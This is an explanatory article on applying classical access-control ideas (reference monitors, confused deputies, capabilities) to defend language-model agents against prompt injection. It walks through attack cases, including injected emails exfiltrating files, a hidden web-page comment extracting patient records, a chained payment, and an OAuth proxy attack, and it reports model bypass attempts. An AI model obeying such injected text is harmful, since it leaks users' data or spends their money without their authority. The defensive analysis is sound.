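# Classical security ideas in the design of language-model agents

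## Agents, prompt injection and the principles of access control

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools. The model requests an action, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. The program carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses what to do next. Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, and a stranger can sometimes use that text to steer what the agent does. Early defences tried to recognise hostile text. From 2023 on, and especially in 2024 and 2025, designers instead assumed that some of it would get through, and limited what the agent could do after reading it.

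Most of the methods come from older research on operating systems and programming languages, where the untrusted party was a program or another user of a shared computer. That research described programs tricked into misusing their authority (the confused deputy) and references that carry permission (capabilities). It also developed ways to split a program so that its exposed part holds little authority (privilege separation) and to label data and follow it through a computation (taint tracking and information-flow control). It is still an open question how well these ideas fit a component that receives instructions in ordinary language.

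### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of the agent loop. In an example adapted from the paper, an office worker asks her agent to summarise three emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. The agent has tools for searching mail, opening files and sending email.

1. The program around the model assembles its context: the developer's standing instructions (the system message), a description of each tool, and the user's request.
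2. The model outputs a sequence of tokens. Their structure shows whether they form a reply in prose or a request for a tool call. Here they request a mail search for the project's name.
3. The program runs the search and appends the three emails to the conversation, as a message with the role "tool".
4. The program turns the whole conversation, emails included, into a single string and feeds it to the model again. The model now requests a call that sends a summary to the manager's address.
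5. The program sends the email, appends the confirmation and queries the model once more. The model produces a prose reply for the user, and the loop ends.

The model itself never sends anything. It produces requests, and the program decides whether to execute them. Costa and colleagues write the model as a function

$$\mathcal{M}: Msg^* \times \mathcal{F}^* \to \text{ToolCall}\ \mathcal{F}\ str^* \mid \text{Assistant}\ str$$

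from a list of messages and a list of available tools to either a tool call with its arguments or a reply. A tool is a function $f: \mathcal{D} \times str^* \to \mathcal{D} \times str$, where $\mathcal{D}$ stands for everything that tools can read and change, such as mailboxes and files. So a tool has two outputs, a changed world and a string, and the string joins the messages from which the model computes its next call. The simplest agent executes every call the model requests. In such an agent, anyone who can influence the string has some influence over what happens to $\mathcal{D}$ next.

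### Prompt injection

Now suppose one of the three emails comes from someone outside the company and includes an instruction to send the project's confidential budget file to an outside address. At step 4 the model reads the user's request and the outsider's instruction in the same string. If it follows the outsider's instruction, it requests the file and then requests an email sending it to that address. Both calls are well formed, and nothing in the loop stops them.

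This is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads makes it act for the text's author instead of its user. Some researchers distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attack arrives in third-party content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for both. Indirect injection, the kind in the example, is the main worry for agents with tools.

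The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. A vulnerable web application builds a database query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the language of database commands. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can close the data field early, and the database runs the rest as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this because the database parses the query with a placeholder for the input and fills it in afterwards, so nothing in the visitor's text can run as a command.

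*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why the cure for SQL injection is not available for agents. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell where code ends and data begins, but ordinary language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The role labels in a conversation are part of the same string as the text they label, and how much weight the model gives them depends on its training. The paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably made models keep instructions and data apart.

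Ignoring every instruction outside the user's message would also be inadequate, because some of those instructions are useful. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers host code and track bugs. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, so text on the page has changed the task and improved the answer. Tool documentation is a clearer example, since an agent has to follow it to use the tool. According to the paper, an attack differs from a useful adjustment in the source of the instruction and how far it changes the task. A model can't determine the source from the wording, because an attacker can word an email however they like.

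### Principals, authority and trust

In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. In the example, the agent acts on behalf of the user, and her permissions should govern what it does. Her manager and the colleagues who wrote the other two emails are also principals, with their own permissions. The outsider can put an email in her inbox but has no other authority in the system.

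The agent has nearly all of the user's permissions. Its tools run under her account, so it can search her whole mailbox, open any file she can open, and send email to any address. The task requires only read access to three emails and permission to send one message to one person, and the attack exploits the permissions the task doesn't need.

Confidentiality concerns who is allowed to learn a piece of data, and integrity concerns how far one can trust that no attacker has shaped it. The two vary independently. Costa and colleagues contrast a search of a corporate database, which returns confidential and trusted data, with a search of the public web, which returns public and untrusted data. The outsider's email could well be private correspondence and still be entirely untrustworthy. In the attack, integrity fails first, when the outsider's text determines a tool call, and confidentiality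 fails afterward, when the file leaves.

Any claim that an agent is secure also depends on some parts that have to work, which security researchers call the trusted computing base. Christodorescu and colleagues describe it as whatever the attacker cannot influence. Their example is the no-execute bit, a hardware flag that prevents the processor from running the contents of a region of memory as instructions. If an agent relies on its model to disregard the outsider's email, the model is part of the trusted computing base, even though the outsider's text is part of the model's input. The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, and nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy. Attackers can also search systematically for harmless-looking inputs that cause a violation, so they may get past a check that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests by finding one it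 allows.

### Anderson's reference monitor

The classical remedy moves the access decision into a separate component. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set this out for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Physical security and protected communication lines kept outsiders away but did not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write programs, so the defence had to operate where programs execute.

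The report divides a system into subjects, such as users and running programs, and objects, such as files and devices. A matrix with a row for each subject and a column for each object records which kinds of access the subject may have. The reference monitor checks every reference that a program makes against those authorisations. Anderson places three requirements on the mechanism that does the checking:

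- It must be tamperproof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
- It must always be invoked. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson found that a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, did not meet these demanding conditions. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was doing work for a user's program. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the conditions either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

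In an agent, the obvious place for a monitor is between the model's request for a tool call and the program's execution of it. Ordinary code can check the request there, and text in an email cannot rewrite that code. Narisetty and colleagues describe every credible defence that works on actions as a reference monitor at this point, and they use the three requirements to diagnose faults. If a side channel leaks data past the monitor, the monitor does not check everything. A policy written by a language model is hard to verify.

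The tool call is not always a good place to check an agent's actions, though. An agent that operates a web browser may have only clicks and keystrokes as tools, and a rule about clicks can hardly distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to the web requests the clicks produce, where it is possible to tell what the agent is doing.

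A larger mismatch is that the monitor checks only what the user is authorised to do. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, requires that a program make only the references authorised for the user on whose behalf it runs. In the example, the user may open the budget file and may write to outside addresses. The agent runs on her behalf, so a monitor with only this rule allows both calls. Anderson was worried about a hostile user, but here the user is honest and the attack comes from the data. A monitor for agents therefore needs more information than whose account is in use, and much of what agent designers have since borrowed supplies it.

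### Four design principles

The 1975 tutorial also contains eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles* for a university course on computer security. Four of these principles matter most for agents.

Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. The developer of a phone app can work out that set in advance because the app has a fixed range of functions. An agent's task isn't known until the user describes it in ordinary language. If the user asks the agent to comment on GitLab issue 745, Christodorescu and colleagues would let it open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions have to change, but the agent's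 context may now contain text that an attacker wrote. Working out new permissions from that context could let the attacker influence them, and wiping the context throws away useful work. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this as an open research problem.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They are also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. Identifying the source is the difficult part for agents, because each tool call comes from the model and anything in the model's context may have contributed to it.

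The principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny access unless stated conditions allow it. The argument for it is that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, which can go unnoticed for a long time in normal use. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases in emails works by prohibition, while a rule that a given task may send mail only to the manager works by permission.

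Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use does not reveal unwanted access paths, so reviewers have to find them by inspecting the mechanism line by line, and they can do that only if it is small. Nobody can inspect a large language model this way, which is a good reason to keep the model out of the monitor.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues for adopting the old principles deliberately. Its framework, AgentSandbox, creates a temporary agent for each task, gives it only the personal data that the task needs, and discards the agent afterwards. The framework's data-sharing policies fit poorly with economy of mechanism, because they are prompts that an automatic optimiser keeps revising. AgentSandbox pairs them with a fixed, rule-based firewall that enforces the hard constraints.

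### From detecting text to limiting actions

The first defences against prompt injection screened text with classifiers or a second model, or trained the agent's own model to refuse injected instructions. These defences reduce successful attacks and are still useful as one layer among several, but they offer no guarantee. A model that screens for injections also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to inject it too. Detectors that appeared nearly perfect on fixed test sets failed against attackers who designed their text to evade them. Anderson had made a related point about the "tiger teams" that tested systems by trying to break in. When a team failed, the system's security remained unknown. Asking the user to approve each sensitive action is also unreliable, because tired or overloaded people approve things they should not. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that once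 an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They accept that agents restricted in this way cannot perform arbitrary tasks.

The main designs from 2023 to 2025 appear below, each with the older idea it draws on most. The matches largely follow the classification by Narisetty and colleagues, and several designs would fit under more than one heading.

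| Year | Design | What it does | Older idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Dual LLM | Keeps untrusted text away from the model that has tools; a second model without tools reads it | Privilege separation |
| 2024 | Tool filtering | Has the model commit to the tools a task needs and disables the others | Least privilege |
| 2025 | Conseca | Draws up a policy for each task from trusted context only | Least privilege |
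| 2025 | RTBAS | Uses labels on data, partly with a language model as judge, to allow or block tool calls | Information-flow control |
| 2025 | CaMeL | Runs a program through an interpreter that checks tags on data before tool calls | Capabilities, information-flow control |
| 2025 | Progent | Checks each tool call against explicit rules | Least privilege |
| 2025 | FIDES | Checks integrity and confidentiality labels before consequential calls | Taint tracking, information-flow control |

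Saltzer and Schroeder use "capability" to mean an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object, but in CaMeL a capability is a tag that records where a value came from and who may read it.

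## Programs tricked into misusing their authority (the confused deputy)

The email attack gets past a monitor that checks only the user's permissions. Many papers on agents classify this failure as a confused deputy problem, in which someone without a permission gets a program that has it to act for them. The term comes from a 1970s accident with a compiler. The fixes for the compiler also stop some attacks on agents, but not all.

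### Hardy's compiler

The story appears in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and Hardy changed only inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A user ran it by typing "RUN (SYSX)FORT" and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a file whose name was written into the compiler's code. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory. The same directory held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL.

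One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had the licence and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output in it. Refusing only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was correct until Tymshare granted the licence, and nobody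 could have seen the problem without examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The licence covered the statistics file, and the permissions of the user who started the compiler covered the debugging output. The compiler's code distinguished these purposes, but a request to open a file contained only a name. The compiler therefore could not indicate which authority it meant to use, and its own authority gave access to the file the user had named. This is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that a program uses without stating which permission it is using or for whom.

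Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could now open the debugging file on the user's authority, so the request would fail if the user had named the billing file. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system protected other things besides files. The rules for opening a file had also grown complicated, and the last version Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it.

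### A formal definition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the case to four conditions. A privilege is a pair $(o, r)$ of an operation and a resource, and $Priv(p)$ is the set of privileges that a principal $p$ holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user $U$, a deputy $D$ and a privilege $(o, r)$ such that:

1. $(o, r) \notin Priv(U)$, so the user lacks the privilege;
2. $(o, r) \in Priv(D)$, so the deputy has it;
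3. $U$ sends a request to $D$;
4. as a consequence of the request, $D$ executes $(o, r)$.

At Tymshare the deputy was the compiler and the privilege was writing to (SYSX)BILL.

Taken literally, these conditions also cover the statistics file. The user is not allowed to write to it, but the compiler is, and the compiler does so because the user ran it. Gallo therefore adds that the request must designate the target and that the requester must not be entitled to cause the action. The first addition excludes the statistics file, since the compiler picks that file itself. The second excludes a payment service that moves money for a customer, who has no direct access to the banking system but is entitled to cause the payment.

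The definition helps explain why an ordinary permission check misses the attack. Suppose an accountant with permission to change the billing file had run the compiler and named that file as the destination. The operating system would have received the same request from the compiler as it did in the attack. A check that considers only the compiler's permissions must allow both requests or refuse both. Gallo proves more generally that if programs hold their own permissions alongside the requester's, no system can rule out confused deputies unless its checks consider what caused each request.

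Gallo's proposal is to attach a set of privileges $C_i$ to each step in a chain of programs. The chain starts with $C_0$, the privileges that the user selected for the request, and each later step may keep or drop privileges but never add any:

$$C_{i+1} \subseteq C_i$$

A privilege missing from $C_0$ is therefore missing from every later step. The proof assumes unforgeable evidence of which step caused which, but Gallo leaves to other work how to produce that evidence. Another open problem is how to stop a manipulated program from treating an action caused by a request as its own housekeeping.

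MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the confused deputy more loosely, as a program that forwards a request without preserving its original source, so that the request appears to come from the program. According to the entry, one could argue that most vulnerabilities with an active attacker involve a confused deputy, since the attacker gets a program with legitimate access to do something unexpected. Used that broadly, the term does little to help a developer decide what to repair.

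### Request forgery on the web

Web browsers are vulnerable much as the compiler is. When a user logs in to a site, the site stores a cookie in her browser, which sends it back with later requests to identify her. According to W3C, which develops web standards, the traditional rule is to attach the cookie to every request to the site, regardless of who sent it. Barth's *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (2011), the cookie standard, lists ambient authority among its security considerations.

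Suppose a user is logged in to her bank and opens a page that an attacker controls. The page makes her browser send a transfer order to the bank's web address, with the attacker's account as the recipient. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the order looks like it came from a logged-in customer, even though the attacker never had the cookie. This is cross-site request forgery. The browser is the deputy, and the attacker's page supplies it with a web address, just as Hardy's user supplied a file name.

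A partial repair is possible because a browser can tell which site a request comes from. *Same-site Cookies* (West and Goodwin, 2016) proposed SameSite, a cookie attribute that site developers can use to ask browsers not to send the cookie with requests from other sites. West and Goodwin claim only that this gives some protection. The compiler's programmers had similar information, since they knew which file name came from the user and which was part of the code. Both repairs based the access decision on a distinction the software could already make.

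### Users who exploit an agent's access

Agents that serve many people often work through an account with more permissions than any one of those people has. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, reserve the term "confused deputy" for users who take advantage of this. In their example an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee may not read the personnel database, but the agent may, because it also does administrative work. If $R$ is the set of permitted accesses, the attack requires

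$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

These are the first two of Gallo's conditions, and the employee's question is the request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 framework for deploying agents across organisations, adds that language models are particularly susceptible because their training generally doesn't teach them to question a user's authority.

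The security company Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate the problem. A patient logs in and chats with a language model, which can call a tool that looks up a patient's history by number. The tool doesn't check who is logged in. When patient 1 asked for patient 2's history, the assistant provided it.

Quarkslab then added to the model's standing instructions that it could only access the logged-in patient's records. The same question now failed. But when the attacker gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study, with a hidden comment saying that the study required the full history of patient 2, the model complied again. Quarkslab then changed the tool to compare the requested number with the patient number in the login session and refuse if they differ. A shorter version removes the number from the tool's inputs and always uses the one from the session. After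 the change, the hidden comment failed even with the original instructions, which contained no restriction.

Hardy's analysis fits this case almost exactly. The patient number is a name that the user supplies, and the tool looked it up using its own access to the whole database. The fix is to make the user's authority govern the lookup. This is simpler than any fix available at Tymshare because each patient may see exactly one record. An assistant for doctors would have to look up which patients each doctor may see, but ordinary code could still control access.

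### Outsiders who supply a goal

Quarkslab's repaired tool would still return patient 1's own record if a stranger's web page led the model to request it. The check would pass because the logged-in patient is entitled to the record. If the assistant could also send email, the stranger might get it to send the record somewhere. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) gives a similar example, an email containing instructions for an assistant called Marvin to delete all of the user's emails. A permission check would pass there too, because Marvin acts on the user's behalf and she is allowed to delete her own emails.

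Whether this counts as a confused deputy depends on who counts as the requester. The user made the only request the agent was supposed to serve, and she has the permissions, so Gallo's first condition fails. The outsider lacks the permissions, but he only emailed somebody's mailbox, and it is debatable whether that was a request to the agent. Siu and colleagues treat indirect prompt injection as a separate case, which they define as an action that follows instructions from an unauthenticated source and doesn't serve the user's task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), by contrast, defines a confused deputy as an agent that has legitimate authority but is redirected by injected content to serve an attacker's goal.

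The broader usage is reasonable, since the outsider does benefit from permissions he lacks, but it obscures the fact that agents need a different fix from Tymshare's compiler. Tymshare's system call let the compiler open the debugging file on the authority of the person who ran it. An agent that did the same would act on the user's authority, which is the authority the outsider wants to use.

The agent also lacks information that the compiler had. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output in separate parts of its code, each with a known purpose. It needed only a way to indicate to the operating system which output it was writing. An agent's tool call doesn't record whether the user's sentence or the outsider's prompted it. Siu and colleagues represent the missing information as a function that takes an action and everything the model has read, and returns the inputs that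 served as instructions. They present this function as an ideal that real systems can only approximate.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences from the operating-system case. The component that decides is probabilistic and depends on its prompt. Authority passes through a chain of people, programs and services. The hostile request arrives inside a document or tool response instead of as an explicit call to the program. In the paper's example, a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request, but not its own read-only restriction, to a second agent that handles finance. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The service at the end of the chain can authenticate its caller but cannot detect that the payment exceeds what the user authorised.

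The invoice case is closer to Hardy's than Marvin's is, because the user granted only permission to read. If that limit had been passed along with the task, as Gallo's rule requires, the payment would have failed regardless of which text prompted it. Gallo treats prompt injection in the same way. When a request authorises only the summary of a document, deleting files cannot be a valid way to continue it. A system can therefore detect the outsider's attack without knowing whose text the model followed, but only if something has first turned the user's request into a list of permissions that is narrower than her own and omits the harmful action.

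An outsider can also do damage within the user's task. Siu and colleagues describe an agent that is ordering ingredients for dinner and reads a recipe page with an instruction to use the payment card ending in 9876. Paying is part of the task, but an outsider has chosen which of the user's cards to charge. This closely resembles the compiler accident, since an outsider supplies the name of a resource and the agent looks it up with authority that the outsider lacks. Siu and colleagues call it a violation because only the user should choose the card. But under their final formula, an action that serves the task doesn't need a trusted source, so the payment would pass the source check. They need this exception because a user may ask an agent to follow a recipe, and the agent then has to use the oven temperature given on the page.

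### The argument that models are "inherently confusable"

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post arguing that language models are a kind of deputy that nobody can fully repair. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a confused deputy attack, a less privileged attacker coerces a privileged component into making a request on the attacker's behalf.
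2. Developers can repair classical vulnerabilities of this sort. Where the fault is a confusion of instructions with data, as in SQL injection, the repair enforces a difference that already exists in how the system processes them.
3. A language model has no such difference to enforce. It predicts the next token from all the text so far.
4. Detecting attacks, marking some text as data and training models to give priority to certain instructions all try to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it.
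5. A language model is therefore "inherently confusable". Developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack but cannot eliminate the risk, and where a system cannot tolerate what remains, a language model may be the wrong choice.

The steps from 3 to 5 don't prove the conclusion. A model might learn to make a distinction reliably even though nothing in its architecture enforces it, and the post sometimes says that prompt injection may never have a complete fix and sometimes that the risk can't be mitigated. But the argument is still a strong reason not to rely on the model for security, since nobody can prove that a model will always make the distinction.

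"Confusion" also means something different for agents than it did for Hardy. The compiler used the wrong authority to do what the user asked; it never mistook a file name for an instruction. After Tymshare's repair, it would still have tried to open the billing file for anyone who asked, but the attempt would have failed. A classical deputy can therefore be safe even if it is easy to fool, and an agent's developer can likewise limit what the agent can do without first making the model reliable.

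David C recommends this too. The post advises designers to assume that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to the model's tools, and to limit what the system can do with deterministic safeguards outside the model. It also endorses a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The NCSC's pessimism therefore applies to the model itself, but much of the damage an attack can do depends on the permissions the model is given.

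Limiting an agent's permissions does not prevent every leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026) places a monitor outside the model that checks every operation that moves data, such as an upload, an email or the creation of another agent. The paper proves that if such a monitor ignores the content and quantity of the data, it cannot prevent leaks to an authorised destination that outsiders can see. For instance, if the user asks an agent to comment on a public web page, the permission to post the comment also allows the agent to publish a secret in it.

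### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the loop and executes the tool calls. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. Mellafe Zuvic assumed that an attacker had already manipulated the model and examined what the framework does with the resulting call.

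All three control which tools an agent can use, which the paper calls capability gating (yet another meaning of "capability"). By default, none has a mandatory check on whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed:

- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right types, and run it. Developers can add a step for human approval, but it isn't part of the default path.
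- LlamaIndex also looks up the tool and passes it the model's arguments. Human approval happens only if the tool's author programs it.
- The Stripe toolkit lets developers restrict the kinds of action available and the scope of the account key. Within those restrictions, it forwards the amount, customer and payment details that the model supplies.

Type checking can confirm that an account number is well formed, but not that it belongs to the right person. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this by giving LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's in a simulated payment system. LangChain executed the call, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

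The paper's own control, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. It refuses calls to any tool that isn't in its policy, any restricted argument outside a list of approved values, and any payment above a ceiling. It requires a key that prevents duplicates for actions that could do harm if repeated, and it refuses the call if any error occurs. The operator writes the policy, and nothing in it may come from the model's output, since an attacker who could influence the policy could approve the harmful call. ScopeGate refused the changed payout account because it wasn't on the approved list.

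ScopeGate also blocked all 48 calls in a prepared set of bypass attempts. The same set had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted a payment amount that was not a number. In a further test, a language model received the reason for each refusal and tried 40 times to get around them. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate stopped them all. All ten legitimate test calls succeeded. The tool's own author ran these small tests, and the paper doesn't claim that they rule out a bypass.

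The paper also draws on a separate test of 27 models by the same author, in which the injected text presents a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. Twelve cheaper models suited to high-volume use attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for fifteen flagship models. The comparison has no confidence interval, and some models in both groups were far from their group's average. The rates measure attempts in a sandbox, not how often deployed systems are harmed.

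The audit shows that frameworks leave the permission check to the developer, so applications built with them may still have one. It doesn't cover Stripe's remote servers, which may also perform their own checks. ScopeGate's lists suit payouts, where the operator knows the few correct accounts in advance. They suit email less well, because users often have good reasons to write to new people, just as Tymshare's users had good reasons to name files in other directories. ScopeGate also doesn't track whose text prompted a call, so its rules would allow an injected request for a refund below the ceiling to an approved customer.

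### Confused deputies in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its documents use "confused deputy" for an attack that doesn't require misleading a language model at all. The deputy is a proxy server that connects many client programs to another company's service. It uses OAuth, a protocol with which a user can let one program act on their account at another service. The proxy identifies itself to that service with a single fixed ID, whichever client it is working for. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describe the attack:

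1. A user connects to the service through the proxy and gives consent. The service stores a cookie in the user's browser that records consent for the proxy's ID.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, giving the attacker's own server as the return address, and sends the user a link that starts an authorisation request.
3. The user clicks the link. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
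4. The proxy's authorisation code goes to the attacker's server. The attacker exchanges it for access tokens and can now use the service as the user.

The cookie shows that the user trusted the proxy, but not which client the user trusted it to serve. To fix this, the proxy has to record which clients each user has approved and ask for consent before it forwards a request from a new one. The attack also depends on the proxy letting clients register themselves automatically. MCP deprecated this feature in July 2026, but proxies that still support it remain exposed. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports closely related flaws in servers deployed by several well-known organisations. These flaws allowed an attacker to take over an account with one click.

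MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also require a server to reject any access token issued for a different service, and forbid it from passing a client's token on to another service. Otherwise the receiving service might assume that the server had checked the token. The best-practices document describes an attack that resembles Quarkslab's medical assistant example, though it doesn't use the term "confused deputy". A server can give a user an identifier for stored work, such as a shopping cart, and accept it as an argument in later calls. If the server doesn't check who is calling, anyone who guesses the identifier can change the user's cart. MCP directs servers not to treat possession of the identifier as proof of identity, and recommends tying it to the user's verified account.

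These rules would not prevent the attack in Willison's example email to Marvin. Marvin could hold a token issued for the right service, with the user's consent, and still use it to delete her mail.

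## References that carry permission (object capabilities)

Capabilities, the references that Hardy wanted to use in place of file names, work well for an agent with one narrow task. They protect a general assistant less well because it holds many capabilities, and the text it reads can influence which one it uses.

### What a capability is

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a capability as an unforgeable token that both designates a resource and grants the right to use it. The idea comes from work on shared computers. An early example is Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design for a supervisor, the core of an operating system. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, count this design among the true capability systems.

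In that design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as read it or run it as a program. To use a segment, a program gives the number of its entry in the list. The program can give any number, but a number without an entry refers to nothing, and only the supervisor can add entries.

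In some programming languages, an ordinary reference to an object works the same way. A program can use an object if it holds a reference to it, and it cannot construct a reference it lacks. This is the object-capability model, which Tallam credits Miller with turning into a general theory. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) addresses the problem that separately written programs that can cooperate can also interfere with each other destructively. It aims to allow the cooperation people intend while keeping that hazard small.

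### How capabilities differ from access lists

In 1971, Lampson described permissions as a matrix of subjects and objects. An access list stores one column of the matrix with a file and records who may use it, while a capability list stores one row with a program and records what the program may use. Miller and colleagues dispute the conclusion, drawn by many people, that the two systems are equivalent because they come from the same matrix. They argue that the matrix shows permissions at a single moment and omits the rules by which permissions change. They also point out practical differences, two of which matter for agents.

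Access lists and capabilities differ first in how a program refers to a file. An access list refers to users, so the program needs a separate way to refer to the file, such as a path, which carries no permission. When a program on a Unix system opens a file, it supplies the path, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. This authority is ambient because the program never selects a permission. With a capability, the program refers to the file and presents the permission in the same act.

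Access lists and capability systems also differ in what they treat as a subject. Somebody has to keep the names in an access list up to date, which is only practical if the subjects rarely change, so in practice the lists name user accounts rather than running programs. An access list therefore can't distinguish an agent running under a user's account from the user. Capability systems treat each running program as a separate subject, so a user could start an agent with only three of her permissions.

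### Passing on, weakening and withdrawing access

Suppose that Alice, Bob and Carol are three objects in a program, and Alice wants Bob to be able to use Carol. She sends Bob a message that contains her reference to Carol. To do this she needs a reference to Bob as well, since messages travel only along references. If $H(X)$ is the set of references that $X$ holds, Alice can bring about

$$H(\text{Bob}) \to H(\text{Bob}) \cup \{\text{Carol}\} \quad \text{only if} \quad \{\text{Bob}, \text{Carol}\} \subseteq H(\text{Alice}).$$

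Permissions therefore cannot leave a group of objects that has no connection to the outside. A designer can keep Alice from sharing anything with Bob by never giving her a reference to him.

Alice can also weaken the permission before she passes it on, which researchers call attenuation. She creates a new object that holds the reference to Carol but forwards only read requests, and gives Bob that object. Bob can wrap it again to restrict it further, but he can't restore the ability to write, because nothing he holds forwards write requests.

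Withdrawing access works through an intermediary too. Nobody can remove a reference from Bob once he has it, and this led to a common belief that capability systems can't revoke access. Miller and colleagues describe a solution that Redell published in 1974:

1. Alice creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch. The forwarder passes messages through the switch to Carol.
2. She gives Bob the forwarder and keeps the switch.
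3. To end Bob's access, she tells the switch to stop, and it drops its reference to Carol.

Bob still has the forwarder, but it no longer passes on his requests. Anyone he gave it to has also lost access. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, traces earlier "proofs" that capabilities cannot support revocation to the assumption that access depends only on who holds which references. But the switch changes what Bob can do without changing which reference he holds.

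Another supposed impossibility result is more instructive for agents. In 1984 Boebert described a system with two security levels. Alice, at the lower level, has a capability to write to a low-level file, and she stores a copy of that capability in the file. Bob, at the higher level, is allowed to read the file, so he can take the capability and use it to write secrets where people at the lower level can read them. Miller and colleagues accept the argument for systems that let programs store capabilities wherever they store data. The attack fails in most capability systems because they keep the two apart. A language model's context has no such separation, so if a developer puts a secret access token there, the model can copy it into an email like any other text.

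The defence of capabilities in *Capability Myths Demolished* did not convince everyone. In a mailing-list discussion, Jerry Leichter called the paper close to a polemic that answers each objection with a new extension to the model (quoted in Frantz, 2015, in a thread on the paper). Gutmann (2015) objected in the same thread that carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions can "demolish" almost anything, whether or not the solutions work in practice. Miller and colleagues do name an implementation of the forwarder, CAP-III. But capabilities are not widely used, and most agents today run on systems that use access lists.

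### The compiler and the file dialog

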